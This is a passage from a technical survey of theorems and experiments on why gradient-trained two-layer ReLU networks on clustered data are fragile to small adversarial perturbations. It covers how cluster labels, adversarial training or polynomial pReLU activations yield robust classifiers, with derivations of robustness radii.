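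**Balancing.** From the second step on, every positive neuron is active on every positive example. The growth of $\beta_{jq}$ then depends only on the number of examples in the cluster and their slopes $g_i$, not on the neuron. The clusters have nearly equal numbers of examples because $n$ is large. Therefore $\beta_{jq}$ can grow at noticeably different rates for two centres only if the margins in their clusters differ.

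Such differences correct themselves. If one cluster gets ahead, its margins are larger and its slopes smaller, so its centre grows more slowly until the others have caught up. To make this precise, Li and colleagues use an error term $\epsilon$ that covers the unequal cluster sizes, the unequal lengths of the noise vectors and the small inner products between examples. They compare a close estimate of the margins for any two examples and argue by induction over the steps:

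- While the gap is below $62\epsilon$, one step is too short to push it above $63\epsilon$.
- Once the gap is at least $62\epsilon$, the slope of the example that is behind is larger by a factor of at least $1+30\epsilon$. This outweighs the errors, and the gap cannot grow.

The estimated margins thus never differ by more than $63\epsilon$, so any two centre coefficients, across all neurons and the centres in their own classes, agree up to a factor of $1+204\epsilon$. The conditions $d\ge k^{10}$ and $n\ge k^7$ make $\epsilon$ shrink faster than $k^{-5/2}$, so the errors stay negligible even when summed over all $k$ centres. Chatterji and Long had introduced this kind of balancing argument for linear classifiers, and Kou and colleagues had applied it to networks whose data contain a single feature.

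A negative neuron moves away from a positive centre whenever an example from that cluster activates it. After a small move, it is inactive on the whole cluster and those examples no longer change it, so its coefficients for the positive centres never exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The biases stay small because their updates lack the factor $d$ that multiplies the growth of the centre coefficients. Gradient descent therefore does not produce the large negative biases that the robust network needs.

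The output at a positive example is then close to the average input of the positive neurons, which is about $\lambda$. Each step raises $\lambda$ by roughly $\frac{2sd}{km}\cdot\frac1{1+e^\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. New noise vectors are almost orthogonal to all the weights, and the network classifies nearly every new point correctly.

### Training on cluster labels

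In the two-class problem, nothing in the loss rewards a neuron for telling two clusters of the same class apart. Li and colleagues therefore also consider training data in which each label gives the example's cluster. They train a network with one output for each cluster,

$$f_q(x)=\frac1h\sum_{r=1}^h\max(0,\;w_{q,r}\cdot x),$$

where $h$ is a constant. The network has no biases, and its output weights are again fixed. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities $p_q=e^{f_q}/\sum_l e^{f_l}$, and gradient descent minimises the average of $-\log p_q$ for the correct clusters.

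This network's two-class decision is the sign of the total probability of the positive clusters minus the total probability of the negative clusters.

Under the same conditions, but with at least $k^8/s$ steps, every weight vector $w_{q,r}$ ends up within $o(1/\sqrt d)$ of $\lambda\mu_q/d$, so each neuron has learned a single centre. An example now pushes away the neurons of every other cluster, including other clusters in its own class, and these neurons soon become inactive on it. The rest of the balancing argument is the same.

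The proof then shows that, for almost every new point, no perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/10$ changes the two-class decision. Such a perturbation changes a neuron's input by at most about $\lambda/5$, so the correct cluster's output stays above $\tfrac34\lambda$ and the other outputs stay below about $\tfrac15\lambda$. The combined probability of many wrong clusters could still outweigh that of the correct one, but not if $\lambda$ is at least $2\ln k$. The extra factor of $k^8$ in the number of steps guarantees that $\lambda$ is this large.

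The constant is again loose. If the weights point exactly along the centres and $\lambda$ is large, the decision at a centre changes only at a distance of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. This distance matches that of the nearest-neighbour rule on tight clusters and is about seven times what the proof guarantees. There must be more than 1,600 clusters for the guaranteed radius to exceed $4\sqrt{d/k}$, the distance that suffices to attack the two-class network.

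Cluster labels alone do not force a network to be robust. Li and colleagues construct a network with the outputs

$$f_q(x)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\bigl(\mu_q+\sum_{l:\,y_l=y_q}\mu_l\bigr)\cdot x\Bigr),$$

in which each neuron adds its own centre to the sum of all the centres in its class. This network identifies almost every cluster correctly and has a training loss close to zero, yet a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its two-class decision. Gradient descent does not end up there. With cluster labels, its implicit bias leads to the robust solution among those that fit the data.

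The remedy requires knowing what the clusters are and labeling every training example with its cluster. This is easy when a two-class task merges existing categories, as in the image experiments below, but other tasks may require annotating the data again. Li and colleagues point to work by Sitawarin and colleagues in which more detailed labels, marking the parts of each object, made image classifiers more robust.

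### Synthetic experiments

The main synthetic experiment uses ten orthogonal clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five for each class, with 1,000 training examples. The two-class network has ten neurons. Training takes 100 steps of size 0.001 from starting weights with standard deviation 0.00001. The dimension, the sample size and the number of steps are all far smaller than the theorem requires.

Li and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each weight vector and each cluster centre. A neuron that exactly averages five orthogonal centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each of them and 0 with the rest. The two-class network showed this pattern, with nearly equal values for all the centres of a neuron's own class and much smaller ones for the other class. When the network was trained on the ten cluster labels instead, each weight vector aligned with one centre and was nearly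 orthogonal to the others.

The neurons average their centres well before the KKT theorem applies. In this experiment, the growth formula for $\lambda$ gives margins of only about 1.7 and an average loss of about 0.17 after 100 steps. With 1,000 examples, the theorem applies only once the average loss falls below about 0.0007.

Varying one setting at a time gave the following results:

| Setting | Values | Does averaging persist? |
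|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 to 50,000 | yes |
| Length of the centres relative to the noise | 0.5 to 2 | yes |
| Shortest and longest centre, relative to $\sqrt d$ | 1.0/1.0 to 0.6/1.4 | yes |
| Cosine between centres | 0.00001 to 0.009 | yes |
| Step size | 0.0001 to 0.01 | only if small |
| Standard deviation of the starting weights | 0.00001 to 0.001 | only if small |

More data does not help, which fits the theorem. However, the test of near-orthogonality is weak, because the largest cosine tried is only half that of two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, which is typically about 0.018.

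The effect of the starting weights fits the first stage of the proof. When their standard deviation is 0.00001, a neuron's starting inputs are about 0.0008 in size, and the first step changes them by about 0.015, enough to activate the neuron on its whole class. At 0.001, the starting inputs are about 0.08, and the first step is too small to do this. But larger starting weights do not necessarily make the network robust, because the KKT theorem for clustered data covers every starting point.

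### How the two-class decision affects robustness

Li and colleagues compared the robustness of both kinds of network using projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps to search for a harmful perturbation of limited length. As the perturbations grew longer, the network trained on ten labels stayed more accurate than the two-class network.

In these tests they read the two-class decision differently from the theorem. They added up the outputs $f_q$ of the five positive clusters and subtracted those of the five negative ones, without the softmax. One can calculate how much this matters for idealised networks whose weights are exact averages or exact centres:

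| Weights | Two-class decision | Radius at a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each class | sign of the output | $\sqrt{d/10}\approx17.5$ |
| One centre per neuron | summed outputs | $\sqrt{d/6}\approx22.6$ |
| One centre per neuron | summed probabilities, large $\lambda$ | $\sqrt{d/2}\approx39.2$ |

When the decision uses summed outputs, a perturbation can raise all five opposing neurons a little, and these small increases add up. The softmax suppresses such small outputs, much as the negative biases do in the robust two-class network. Learning one centre per neuron is therefore not enough for a large radius, and using summed outputs probably understates what cluster labels can achieve. The trained neurons are probably slightly inactive on the other clusters, which would make the real radius somewhat larger than 22.6.

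Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on examples that an attack has perturbed. This needs only the two class labels but requires running the attack at every step. They used a wider network of 100 neurons and got the best results with perturbations of length 40, close to the $\sqrt{d/2}\approx39.2$ of the most robust network in the table. The neurons then tended towards single centres, though less clearly than with cluster labels. The network was much more robust than the ordinary two-class network and slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels.

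### Image experiments

For images, Li and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task by merging its first five categories into one class and the remaining five into another. They took a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, pretrained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons, and trained only this new part. They defined each category's "centre" as the average of the pretrained network's last hidden layer over that category's images. The cosines showed the same patterns as in the synthetic data: neurons aligned with averages of the centres when trained on two labels, and with single centres when trained on all ten.

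This experiment tests the theorem on real features, but the features probably came from training on the ten categories, which tends to put each category's images in a separate cluster. The experiment shows that the last layers average clusters when their input is clustered, but not whether a network trained on two labels from the beginning would form such clusters.

In another experiment, ResNet18 networks trained from scratch on ten labels were more robust to the attack than those trained on two. This held on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The two-class task for MNIST was to tell odd digits from even ones.

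Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging, perhaps in forms more complicated than a linear average, is one of the main causes of fragility in deep networks. The robustness of the networks trained from scratch is consistent with this. But ten labels also give the network more information about each image and change the loss, and either could improve robustness without changing how the network combines features. The cosine measurements would help distinguish these explanations, but they cover only the synthetic networks and the retrained final layers.

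## Polynomial ReLU networks that become robust

Training on cluster labels leads gradient descent to a robust network on clustered data, but requires knowing the clusters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Hancheng Min and René Vidal kept the two class labels and replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. They conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights then learns the individual cluster centres. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), they proved a version of this conjecture and showed that the resulting network is almost as robust as any classifier can be. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, the kind of clustered data used in the two previous treatments of clusters.)

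Both papers use the clustered model of Frei and colleagues with exactly orthogonal centres, but divide every input by $\sqrt d$. The centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ therefore have norm 1, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, so its length is about $\sigma$. Multiplying a radius from this section by $\sqrt d$ puts it on the same scale as the earlier ones. The positive class has $k_+$ clusters and the negative class has $k_-$.

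### The activation

Min and Vidal call their activation pReLU. The network is

$$f_p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\frac{\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}},\qquad p\ge1,$$

with no biases. At $p=1$ it is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. For an input of norm 1, $w_j\cdot x$ equals $\|w_j\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $w_j$ and $x$, so each neuron contributes

$$v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)\,\cos^{p-1}(w_j,x).$$

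The extra factor shrinks the neuron's output more as the angle between the input and the neuron grows. If the angle is 60 degrees, the neuron produces half of its largest possible output at $p=1$ and an eighth of it at $p=3$. At 80 degrees, it produces about 17% at $p=1$ and 0.5% at $p=3$.

Dividing by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ keeps each neuron's output proportional to the norm of its weight vector, whatever $p$ is, so the network is still homogeneous in its parameters. But multiplying the input by $a>0$ multiplies the output by $a^p$. When $p$ is large, a moderate difference in input norm makes the output extremely small or large, so the data need to be normalised before training.

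### Radii of the averaging and single-centre classifiers

Min and Vidal compare two classifiers that such networks can represent. The first, $F$, is the feature-averaging function, whose two ReLU neurons have the sums of the two classes' centres as their weight vectors. The second has one pReLU neuron for each centre:

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot x)^p-\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot x)^p .$$

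Both $F$ and $F^{(p)}$ classify almost every new point correctly when $d$ is much larger than $\sigma^2k^2$. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* proves that they differ greatly in robustness. For $F$, a perturbation slightly longer than $1/\sqrt k$ flips the classification of almost every new point, and no perturbation slightly shorter does. For $F^{(p)}$ with $p\ge2$, the threshold is $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$, however many clusters there are.

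The paper gives no threshold for $F^{(1)}$, the ReLU network with one neuron per centre, but at a centre without noise one can derive the radius for every $p$. Take a positive centre $\mu_1$. The cheapest attack on $F^{(p)}$ lowers the component of the input along $\mu_1$ from 1 to $1-a$ and raises its component along each opposing centre from 0 to some $b_q\ge0$. Moving in any other direction adds length and does not help. The positive output is then $(1-a)^p$, so the attack reaches the decision boundary when

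$$\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}b_q^p=(1-a)^p,\qquad\text{at a length of}\qquad\sqrt{a^2+\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}b_q^2}.$$

With $p=1$, only the sum of the $b_q$ matters. Spreading that sum evenly over the $k_-$ opposing centres minimises the squared length, giving $a^2+(1-a)^2/k_-$. This is smallest at $a=1/(1+k_-)$, where the radius is $1/\sqrt{1+k_-}$.

When $p\ge2$, the sum of the $b_q^p$ is at most $\bigl(\sum_q b_q^2\bigr)^{p/2}$, with equality when a single $b_q$ is non-zero. Spreading an attack of a given length over several centres therefore doesn't make it stronger. The best choice is $a=b_q=\tfrac12$ for one opposing centre, which moves the input to the midpoint between the two centres, a distance of $\sqrt2/2$ away. For $1\le p\le2$, the same calculation gives a radius of $1/\sqrt{1+k_-^{2/p-1}}$.

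For $F$, the radius at a centre is again $1/\sqrt k$. With equally many clusters in each class, the radii are:

| Classifier | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, one ReLU neuron per class | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| $F^{(1)}$, one ReLU neuron per centre | 0.408 | 0.140 |
| $F^{(1.5)}$ | 0.607 | 0.462 |
| $F^{(p)}$ with $p\ge2$ | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The values 0.316, 0.408 and 0.707, multiplied by $\sqrt{3072}$, are the radii of the three idealised networks in the ten-cluster experiment on feature averaging. The power $p$ closes the gap between the last two here, as the softmax did in that experiment.

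Giving each centre its own neuron thus helps only a little if the activation is still a plain ReLU. Most of the improvement comes from the power, which shrinks small inputs. Suppose a perturbation of length 0.5 is spread evenly along 50 opposing centres. Each opposing neuron then has an input of about 0.07. With $p=1$, their outputs add up to 3.5, while with $p=3$ they add up to only 0.018. Putting the whole length along one centre would give 0.125 at $p=3$, seven times as much. The power thus suppresses small inputs, as the negative biases do in the robust ReLU network.

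### The largest radius any classifier can have

Two cluster centres of norm 1 at a right angle are $\sqrt2$ apart, so a radius of $\sqrt2/2$ is half the distance between them. Min and Vidal prove that, on these data, perturbations of this length can make any classifier wrong on at least a fraction $c$ of new points, where $c$ is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

The proof looks at midpoints. Fix one noise vector $\xi$ and, for every pair of a positive centre $\mu_q$ and a negative centre $\mu_l$, consider the point

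$$\frac{\mu_q+\mu_l}2+\xi .$$

This point lies exactly $\sqrt2/2$ from both $\mu_q+\xi$ and $\mu_l+\xi$. The classifier's output there is wrong for one of these two examples, so that example is vulnerable. For a fixed $\xi$, the outputs form a grid with a row for each positive centre and a column for each negative one. If every row contains a negative output, all $k_+$ positive examples are vulnerable. Otherwise some row contains only positive outputs, so every column contains a positive output and all $k_-$ negative examples are vulnerable. So for every $\xi$, at least $\min(k_+,k_-)$ of the $k$ examples are vulnerable, and averaging over $\xi$ gives the fraction $c$.

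This limit is nearly attainable. The classifier with the fewest errors on unperturbed data, known as the Bayes classifier, compares

$$\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\exp\Bigl(\frac{d\,\mu_q\cdot x}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}\exp\Bigl(\frac{d\,\mu_q\cdot x}{\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

When $d/\sigma^2$ is large, the largest term dominates each sum, and the classifier almost always chooses the class of the nearest centre. Min and Vidal show that it withstands every perturbation of length $(\sqrt2-\nu)/2$ with probability at least $1-2k\exp(-d\nu^2/64\sigma^2)$, unless $\nu$ is extremely small. With ten clusters, $d=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it withstands every perturbation of length 0.63 on all but about one in $10^{14}$ new points. On these data, the most accurate classifier is therefore also close to the most robust one.

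For large $p$, $F^{(p)}$ approximates the same rule. Taking the $p$-th root of each of its two sums does not change which is larger, and each root is close to the largest number being raised to the power $p$ in that sum. The radius calculation shows that $p=2$ is already enough to reach the limit at a centre.

### Early alignment

A robust pReLU network can exist without training finding it. Min and Vidal's argument that training does find it relies on how networks with very small initial weights behave, which Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described for ReLU networks in 2018. During an initial period called the alignment phase, the weight vectors stay tiny but turn towards certain directions. They grow long enough to fit the data only later.

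The activation determines which directions these are. Suppose that the training set consists of the exact centres, and that each neuron starts with $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$. Gradient flow preserves this equality, and the sign of $v_j$ never changes. While the network's outputs are close to zero, every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient. The direction $u=w_j/\|w_j\|$ of a positive neuron then moves over the unit sphere along the steepest ascent of

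$$\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot u)^p-\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot u)^p .$$

This is $F^{(p)}(u)$, and negative neurons follow steepest descent on the same function. The second sum only pushes a positive neuron away from negative centres. Once that push becomes negligible, the neuron turns towards a direction that maximises the sum of the $p$-th powers of its inner products with its own class's centres.

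Let $u_q=\mu_q\cdot u$ denote these inner products. If the neuron points along the average of its class, each $u_q$ is $1/\sqrt{k_+}$, and the sum of their $p$-th powers is $k_+^{1-p/2}$. If it points along a single centre, the sum is 1.

- At $p=1$, the average gives $\sqrt{k_+}$, which is the largest possible value.
- At $p=2$, every combination of the centres gives exactly 1, so the sum favours none of them.
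- At $p=3$, the average gives only $1/\sqrt{k_+}$, and each single centre is a maximum.

The equation of motion also shows how the neuron gets there. For two positive centres $q$ and $r$ on which the neuron is active, it implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{u_q}{u_r}=p\,\bigl(u_q^{\,p-2}-u_r^{\,p-2}\bigr).$$

Suppose $u_q$ is the larger of the two. At $p=1$ the right-hand side is negative, so the smaller inner product catches up until all are equal. At $p=2$ it is zero, and the neuron keeps its initial mixture of centres. For $p$ above 2 it is positive, so the centre that started closest gains on the others, and the neuron ends up pointing at it. Different neurons start closest to different centres, so with enough neurons, each centre ends up with at least one neuron pointing at it.

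At $p=1$ and without noise, a neuron that starts inactive on some of its class's centres turns only towards the average of the others. This hardly affects the final network, because neurons that average the whole class grow fastest. By the equation for a neuron's length, $\log\|w_j\|$ grows during alignment at a rate equal to the sum being maximised, which is $\sqrt s$ for a neuron that averages $s$ centres. If at least one neuron starts active on the whole class and the initial weights are small enough, neurons that average the whole class dominate the network by the time it starts to fit the data.

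### What the 2024 paper proves and conjectures

Min and Vidal prove their radii for $F$ and $F^{(p)}$, but these classifiers are written down by hand. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* proves two results about training, both limited to the alignment phase and to a training set that consists of the exact centres.

The first result justifies the equation of motion. If the initial weights have size $\epsilon$, the true velocity of every neuron's direction differs from the velocity given by the equation by at most order $\epsilon k\sqrt m$, for a time of order $\frac1k\log\frac1{\epsilon\sqrt m}$. With smaller initial weights, the equation is more accurate and holds for longer.

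The second result concerns neurons already close to one of the candidate directions. At $p=1$, a positive neuron at a certain small angle from the average of its class moves closer to that average, so it cannot leave the neighbourhood during this phase. For $p\ge3$, such a neuron moves away from the average, and a neuron close to a single centre of its class moves closer to that centre. The claim about single centres fails at $p=1$, although the theorem is worded as if it held for every $p\ge1$. With two positive centres, a ReLU neuron that is active on both and close to one of them turns away from that centre towards the average, as the paper's two-centre illustration shows.

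These results show which way neurons turn near particular directions. They do not show that a neuron starting elsewhere reaches a centre, that the same happens with noisy data, or what the network looks like once it fits the training set. To cover these steps, Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights on noisy samples brings the network close to a positive multiple of $F$ at $p=1$ and of $F^{(p)}$ at $p\ge3$. The radii would then also hold for the trained network, up to the approximation error. *Feature Averaging* later proved a version of the $p=1$ case by analysing gradient descent for plain ReLU.

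### Experiments with pReLU

To test the conjecture, Min and Vidal trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters, six of them positive, in 1,000 dimensions. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 100 and a step size of 0.2 for 200,000 passes over the data. The initial weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. For each noise level, they repeated the training ten times and estimated the largest difference between the rescaled network and the predicted classifier over all inputs of norm 1.

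At $p=1$ the trained network was close to $F$, though slightly less close as the noise increased, and at $p=3$ it was close to $F^{(3)}$. The neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages at $p=1$ and along the ten centres at $p=3$. Under projected gradient descent, the $p=3$ network kept its accuracy at much larger attack radii than the $p=1$ network. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile but the pReLU network did not, as expected from the radii $1/\sqrt k$ and $\sqrt2/2$.

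Min and Vidal then experimented on real images, where the assumptions do not hold. They trained networks of 500 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each digit as a cluster. They subtracted the average image from each image and scaled the results to equal length, which leaves images of different digits with small or negative inner products. They used initial weights of ordinary size and trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Robustness improved as $p$ increased, and accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher for $p>1$ than for ReLU.

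They also trained on the original ten-digit task, which has no hidden clusters within the classes, and measured accuracy under several kinds of attack. In the table, a pixel limit caps the change to any one pixel, and a length limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The values are averages over five runs.

| Attack | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
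| Pixel limit 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Pixel limit 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Length limit 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Length limit 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

These gains are large for a change that reduces accuracy very little and requires no adversarial examples during training. But they probably don't come from early alignment. The initial weights were not small, and Min and Vidal found that the neurons did not learn individual digits on the odd-even task. The largest gain under every attack also comes from moving from $p=1$ to $p=2$, where the alignment argument predicts no preference for single centres. Suppression of small inputs, which is already enough to give $F^{(2)}$ its full radius, fits this pattern better.

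Min and Vidal suggest another explanation. The matrix of the hidden layer's outputs on all training images had a much larger stable rank with pReLU, which means that the network distinguishes more patterns within each class. They conjecture that this makes it more robust. The measured accuracies are also only upper limits on the true robust accuracies, because the attacks use gradients and may miss perturbations that a stronger search would find.

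In a third experiment, Min and Vidal extracted features from the Caltech256 photographs with ResNet152, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They merged the 256 categories into ten arbitrary classes, so that each class contained many clusters, and trained pReLU networks of 2,000 neurons on the features. Both accuracy and robustness again improved as $p$ increased.

### A convergence theorem

Min and Vidal prove the conjecture's second half for every $p>2$, under conditions on the data, the loss and the initial weights. Let $\sigma_0$ be a small upper limit on the noise level $\sigma$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires the following:

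| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Dimension $d$ | at least $1/\sigma_0^2$ |
| Training examples per cluster | the same number for each, between $1/\sigma_0^2$ and $e^{1/\sigma_0^2}$ |
| Loss | squared difference between output and label |
| Size of the initial weights | $\sigma_0^{8k}$, with $\lvert v_j\rvert=\lVert w_j\rVert$ |
| Initial directions | each neuron clearly closest to one centre of its class, or clearly inactive on all of them |
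| Neurons per centre | at least one that starts closest to it |

With high probability over the training set, the network then comes within the order of $\sigma_0^2$ of $F^{(p)}$ on all inputs of norm 1. It does so after a time of order $\log(1/\sigma_0)$ and stays that close for a further time of order $\sigma_0^{-\min(p-2,\,2)}$. Throughout this window it withstands perturbations of length

$$\frac{\sqrt2}2-\tilde O\bigl(\sigma_0^{2/p}\bigr)$$

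on almost every new point, where $\tilde O$ hides the constants and logarithms. As the noise goes to zero, the radius approaches the best that any classifier can achieve.

The proof first shows that, in the alignment phase, each neuron turns toward its nearest centre until the cosine of the angle between them is within order $\sigma_0^2$ of 1. All neurons must finish turning while the network's outputs are still negligible. The neurons' lengths grow exponentially, so the time available is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)/k$. The initial weights therefore have to be as small as a power of $\sigma_0$ whose exponent is proportional to $k$.

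**Convergence phase.** Let $z$ be the sum of $\|w_j\|^2$ over the neurons that point at one centre. The output at that centre is close to $\pm z$. With the squared loss, $z$ grows at a rate proportional to $z(1-z)$, so it approaches 1 for every centre, and the network approaches $F^{(p)}$ with no unknown scaling factor. The other clusters pull on these neurons only very weakly, because the neurons are almost orthogonal to them and the pull is raised to a high power. The neurons' cosines can therefore fall at a rate of at most order $\sigma_0^{\min(p,4)}$, which determines the length of the time window.

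Min and Vidal show that a network within $\nu$ of $F^{(p)}$, after rescaling, has a radius of at least $(\sqrt2-8\nu^{1/p})/2$ on almost every new point. Their statement assumes that the network's output is proportional to the length of the input, but a pReLU network's output is proportional to the $p$-th power of that length. Repeating the calculation with the correct power gives the same radius.

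Because of the $p$-th root, this guarantee requires a very small $\nu$. At $p=3$, it is vacuous unless $\nu$ is below about 0.0055, and guaranteeing a radius of 0.6 requires $\nu$ to be below about 0.00002. If every hidden constant were 1, the theorem would require a noise level of at most 0.0044, at least 52,000 dimensions, and at least 52,000 examples per cluster. For ten clusters, the initial weights would be around $10^{-188}$. The clustered fragility theorem, in contrast, allows a noise level of 1. The experiments succeed at $\sigma=0.1$ with initial weights of $10^{-7}$, so these conditions come more from the proof technique than from the requirements of training.

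Some of the other restrictions could probably be removed. The upper limit on the number of examples ensures that every example is close enough to its centre to activate the neurons pointing towards that centre, but examples too far away would be rare even without the limit. The squared loss is easier to analyse than the logistic loss only in the second phase, because during alignment the outputs are near zero, where all the usual losses have the same slope up to a constant factor.

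Min and Vidal consider the condition on the initial directions the hardest to remove, because random initial weights violate it. The cosine between a random vector and a fixed centre is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so a random neuron is not clearly closest to any centre. The sampled examples can then determine which centre it turns towards, which the proof does not yet handle. Neurons also turn slowly at first, because a neuron's cosine $u_q$ with a centre initially grows at a rate of only about $p\,u_q^{p-1}$. In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, $p=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, networks with random initial directions still approached $F^{(3)}$, but their neurons took longer to align than those in networks whose initial weights Min and Vidal had nudged towards the centres.

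### Dependence on the starting point

The fragility theorems for plain ReLU networks hold for any starting point because every KKT point is fragile. No such argument could establish robustness for pReLU, because some of its KKT points are fragile too. The network is still homogeneous in its parameters, so the theorem about KKT points still applies when the loss is exponential or logistic. For a training set of exact centres and $p>1$, one can check that $F^{(p)}$ satisfies the stationarity equations with every multiplier equal to 1, and so does a network with one pReLU neuron along each class average. The second network gives every example a margin of 1 and has the same decision boundary as $F$, so its radius is only $1/\sqrt k$.

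The parameter norm does favour the robust network once $p$ exceeds 2. The squared norm is $2k$ for the network with one neuron per centre and $2(k_+^{p/2}+k_-^{p/2})$ for the one that averages. For ten balanced clusters this gives:

| | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per centre | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One neuron per class | 8.9 | 20 | 44.7 |

The preference changes at $p=2$, the same power at which early alignment stops favouring the average. Neither paper makes this comparison. But gradient flow need not reach the KKT point with the smallest norm, so the smaller norm does not guarantee a robust network. A proof has to follow training from a particular kind of initialization, as Min and Vidal do.

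Min and Vidal's experiments confirm that the size of the initial weights matters. They used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, 20,000 training examples and networks of 200 neurons without biases. With initial weights of standard deviation 0.01, the pReLU network with $p=3$ became about as robust as the Bayes classifier. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same kind of network also reached perfect training accuracy but was not robust. They connect this to work by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi on data that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Training hardly changes the parts of the weights orthogonal to that subspace, so large initial weights can leave the network sensitive to perturbations in those directions.

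A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier, all trained on the same data from small initial weights, were also not robust. An ordinary polynomial ReLU network, with neurons of the form $v_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)^3$, was not robust either. It differs from pReLU with $p=3$ only in that it does not divide by $\|w_j\|^2$, and the two models can represent exactly the same functions because the output weight $v_j$ can absorb that factor. The division changes only the path that gradient descent takes through these functions, but in this experiment that change determined whether the trained network was robust.

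## The cases compared and the limits of their assumptions

The table compares the main theorems. Every radius is for inputs of norm about $\sqrt d$ and classes of similar size, and "order" means up to constants and logarithms.

| Data | Activation | Biases | Layers trained | Time | Points | Radius reached | Radius possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal points | ReLU | yes | both | limit | training | order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at most | order $\sqrt d$ |
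| Nearly orthogonal points | leaky ReLU | no | hidden | limit | training | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $\sqrt d/2$, with biases |
| Clusters, nearly orthogonal centres | ReLU | yes | both | limit | new | order $\sqrt{d/k}$ at most | at least $\sqrt d/8$ |
| Clusters, orthogonal centres | ReLU | yes | hidden | finite | new | order $\sqrt{d/k}$ at most | at least $\sqrt d/3$ |
| The same, with cluster labels | ReLU and softmax | no | hidden | finite | new | at least $\sqrt d/10$ | at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ |
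| Tight clusters, orthogonal centres | pReLU, $p>2$ | no | both | finite | new | close to $\sqrt{d/2}$ | $\sqrt{d/2}$ |

Vardi and colleagues proved the result for nearly orthogonal points and plain ReLU, and Frei and colleagues proved the limit result for clusters. *Feature Averaging* contains both finite-time results for ReLU, and Min and Vidal proved the finite-time result for pReLU. For exactly orthogonal points and equal groups of positive and negative neurons, the radius for leaky ReLU follows from the linear boundary in the 2022 leaky ReLU paper.

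The differences in biases and trained layers have little effect on the two limit proofs for plain ReLU. These proofs use the stationarity equations for $w_j$ and $b_j$ but not the one for $v_j$, so they also work when the output weights stay fixed at non-zero values. Without biases, a few terms equal to 1 disappear from the estimates and the argument is otherwise the same.

The initialization matters more, because the limit theorems cover every initialization from which training fits the data, while the theorems behind both robust results require very small initial weights.

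Few of these results differ from each other in only one respect. Two comparisons come closest to being controlled. The two theorems in *Feature Averaging* share their data and nearly all their training conditions, but use different labels and losses. In Min and Vidal's experiments, only the power $p$ changes.

### Three routes to a robust network

A perturbation spread over many cluster centres makes small changes to the inputs of a network's neurons, and a robust network has to suppress these changes. Negative biases do this before the activation, the power in pReLU within the activation, and the softmax after the output.

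Gradient flow does not find the negative biases. For exactly orthogonal training points, one can show that no neuron has a negative bias at any KKT point. Suppose that example $i$ contributes to neuron $j$, so that $\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}>0$ and $v_j\ne0$. The example is then not on the neuron's inactive side, so

$$w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\ge0,\qquad\text{where}\qquad w_j\cdot x_i=\lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}\,d .$$

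If a contributing example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ with the opposite sign to $v_j$, then $w_j\cdot x_i$ is negative, so $b_j$ must be positive. If the labels of all contributing examples have the same sign as $v_j$, every term in the equation for $b_j$ is positive, so $b_j$ is too. A neuron with no contributing examples has zero weights and zero bias. Therefore, no possible limit, at any width, has the thresholds that make the robust network robust.

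Cluster labels and pReLU avoid the problem because neither needs negative biases. They can also have a larger radius than the hand-built network with negative biases. For ten orthogonal clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the radius at a cluster centre is 17.5 for feature averaging, 27.7 for the hand-built network, and 39.2 for single-centre neurons with the softmax or a power of at least 2.

Of these two approaches, pReLU is easier to try because it needs no cluster labels, though its gains on real images probably have a different cause from the one its theorem describes.

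### The conditions in numbers

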